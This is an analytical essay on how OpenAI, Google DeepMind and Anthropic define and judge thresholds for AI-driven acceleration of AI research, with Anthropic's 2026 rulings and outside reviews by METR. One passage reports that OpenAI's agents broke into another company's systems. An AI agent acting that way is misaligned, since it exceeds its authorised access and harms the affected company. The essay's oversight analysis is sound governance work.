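The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would have as an assistant in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and can sustain that pace for several months.

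The High threshold is a level of uplift, so a company could reach it without any acceleration, for example if research got harder as fast as AI became more helpful. The speed test for Critical does measure pace, but *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that it would be triggered too late, after roughly three years' worth of progress. At five times the normal pace, that much progress takes about seven months, a fair reading of "several" months. The paper also notes that OpenAI has no rule for deciding whether two generational improvements are equivalent.

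Google DeepMind also sets separate levels for replacing researchers and for speeding up research. In version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, one level requires AI that can do all the work of any Google team devoted to improving AI, at about the same cost. The other requires that people have used AI to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Version 3.1 keeps critical levels for machine-learning research and, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, adds "tracked" levels, which prompt an assessment of some risks before they become critical.

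| Threshold | Baseline | Unit of progress | Required duration | How AI's part is separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, acceleration | Expected rate and fastest extended rate without significant AI help | Overall AI capabilities | None stated for the doubling | Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part |
| OpenAI, High | Researchers in 2024 | Help equal to a mid-career engineer | None stated | Covers only help from the model |
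| OpenAI, Critical (speed test) | Progress in 2024 | A generation of models | Several months | The model must cause the improvement |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration (version 3.0) | Historical rates | AI progress, with no scale given | None stated | The speed-up must result from using AI |

None of these definitions includes a method for the last column. A company could use Anthropic's wording to reject an acceleration that came entirely from new chips, but it would still have to estimate how much the chips contributed.

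### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether progress had accelerated. Its *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) introduced a slope ratio, which compares the pace of progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index before and after a chosen date. The curve bent upwards at Claude Mythos Preview. *Overview*, a summary of the card, gives the acceleration as 1.86-fold to 4.3-fold, depending on the date chosen.

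One unusually good model can produce a range that wide. Anthropic later reported, in a passage quoted in a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, that its best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year and that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that trend line. This put it about five months ahead of the trend. The table shows the pace from a point on the line to Mythos Preview, calculated from those two figures.

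| Starting point before Mythos Preview | Points gained per year | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 48 | 3.6 |
| 4 months | 31 | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 25 | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 19 | 1.4 |

This method is simpler than fitting a slope to many models, but it shows why a doubling must last a minimum time to count, since the same jump passes the test when measured over four months and fails when measured over six.

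Anthropic did not declare the threshold crossed, mainly because it traced the bend to particular research advances that people had made "without meaningful assistance from the models then available". That explanation comes from a passage of the card that andsoitis posted on Hacker News. Anthropic promised to keep watching for an acceleration that it could trace to AI.

Anthropic also followed up claims by its own staff that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes Anthropic's finding that each contribution was real, but smaller than people first thought or different in kind. In some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic noted that it had checked only the positive claims, which could bias the result.

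Tracing the ideas behind a jump is a sensible way to explain it, but can easily miss AI's help when that help is spread across many small tasks. If AI makes a thousand routine experiments 20 per cent faster, researchers reach every breakthrough sooner, even though no single breakthrough can be traced to AI. It would be more useful to ask how much later the same people would have made their advances without AI. Anthropic has not described the advances in enough detail for outsiders to judge.

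The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only about one point above the old line. The commenter who quoted the figures concluded that Mythos Preview had probably not done much to speed up Anthropic's research. Opus 4.7's score is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the model scored lower than Mythos Preview and so was not a new frontier model, and Anthropic excludes such models from its slope ratio.

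### Rulings from June to September

Some later decisions relied on comparisons with an earlier model. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) placed that model below the acceleration threshold because it did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was about as capable at AI research as Mythos 5, was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, and was below the threshold.

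Comparing a model with a stronger one works well for judging whether it can replace researchers, because if the stronger model can't do the job, the weaker one can't either. The comparison works less well for judging acceleration, which depends on the whole series of models and on how the laboratory uses them. A laboratory could speed up considerably by using an existing model more effectively.

By August, Anthropic was "less confident" than before that the pace of progress had not doubled, according to SiliconANGLE. The company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company's clearest tests no longer registered improvements.

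The August risk report also covered an unreleased system, known as Model 2, which exposed a problem with the unit of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, about a month's progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 54.8 for Mythos Preview and 50.3 for Mythos 5. He suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't give it many general skills. If so, an index of overall capabilities could miss an improvement in exactly the skills that drive the feedback loop. (The newer Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview, so small differences on the research test may not mean much.)

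OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI judges each category separately, so this does not imply that Astra reached Critical for self-improvement. The company's claim to have an automated research intern is more relevant to the High level for self-improvement. Whether such an intern is as useful as a mid-career engineer depends heavily on how much supervision it needs.

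### Amodei, Marcus and the missing doubling

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI had advanced "drastically faster" because AI was building AI. In its card for Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, the company reported that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, thinks recent models are close to the existing trend.

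All three could be right if they are making different comparisons. In this invented example, AI helps more every year while the remaining research gets harder.

| Year | Pace without AI, in points per year | Factor by which AI raises the pace | Observed pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 | 1.2 | 14 |
| 2 | 9.3 | 1.5 | 14 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 14 |

In the third year, progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, which some might call drastically faster. But the models are exactly on trend and the pace has not doubled, so Anthropic would not declare its threshold crossed. AI is helping more than before, yet the pace is unchanged. A steady trend therefore doesn't show whether AI is helping, since the pace would also stay at 14 if AI contributed nothing and research got no harder.

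The statements could also be compatible if progress has sped up, but by less than a factor of two. Suppose the pace rises from 14 points a year to 21. After six months the best model would be 3.5 points above the old trend, a gap that the timing of a single release could hide. After two years it would be 14 points above, too far to reasonably call close to trend.

Amodei and Marcus disagree if Amodei meant that models are now improving much faster than they did a year or two ago and Marcus meant that they are not. But their evidence may come from different groups of models. The record score among public models rose at a steady 14 points a year up to the summer of 2026, which favours Marcus for the industry as a whole. The evidence for Anthropic favours Amodei, because METR's October study found that the company's progress, including unreleased models, was 1.9 times as fast as before.

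METR's study also puts Anthropic very close to its own threshold. The 95 per cent interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, includes a doubling. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. On these figures, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution, so automation seems to explain a substantial part of the acceleration, as the threshold requires. Anthropic's policy also covers an expected doubling, and METR found that AI's contribution was still growing.

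The case for declaring the threshold crossed is therefore fairly strong. The main reason to hesitate is that the baseline may be too low. METR warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and the policy requires double the fastest rate sustained over an extended period without significant AI help. If that rate was 20 per cent higher than METR's baseline, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.

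### Who checks the company's judgement

Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer make the final decision on its risk reports. They have reasons both to declare an acceleration and to avoid declaring one. Saying that AI is speeding up its research may impress a company's investors and customers, but declaring a threshold crossed invites closer scrutiny and may force the company to delay a model. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that at this threshold Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant safety goals in its public roadmap, but commits to delaying development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

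The company can also change the definition. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, then reworded this threshold in April and July. Both revisions made it clearer, but the July one also ruled out a case that some readers might have counted as crossing the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz expects any leading laboratory to reword a threshold or find a way around it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He thinks companies should honour their thresholds even then, because a commitment is of little use if the company can reconsider it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

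Anthropic's rules require outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has judged to be over the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. If Anthropic wrongly judges a model to be below the threshold, it also avoids the review most likely to find the mistake. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can request a review at any time but did not request one for the August report.

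Voluntary reviews have been useful. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February report that argued there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. It found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to show much, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could automate all the work.

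METR's later study at Anthropic went further because METR's staff analysed the pace of progress themselves, but Anthropic's redactions still keep other researchers from fully checking the result.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group oversees the company's framework. According to the critique of OpenAI's red line, self-improvement was the only category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluators. Experts had already struggled to understand how OpenAI applied its cybersecurity levels. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that if the break-in did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain "how this threshold works".

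The same critique proposes that an independent body should measure METR's time horizon, and that OpenAI should halt when the horizon passes two months. This would take the decision away from the company, but two months is about 330 working hours, about 20 times the longest horizon METR considers reliable with its current tasks. The horizon also measures how capable a model is, not how fast capabilities are improving, so a company could reach two months through steady progress without any acceleration.

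California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act provides another check by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it lets them set the thresholds. OpenAI (2026) explains in a separate Frontier Governance Framework how it meets this law and the European Union's code of practice, and Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate documents. A regulator could penalise a company for ignoring its published framework, but would find it much harder to challenge a judgement about whether AI or a human idea had caused progress to accelerate.
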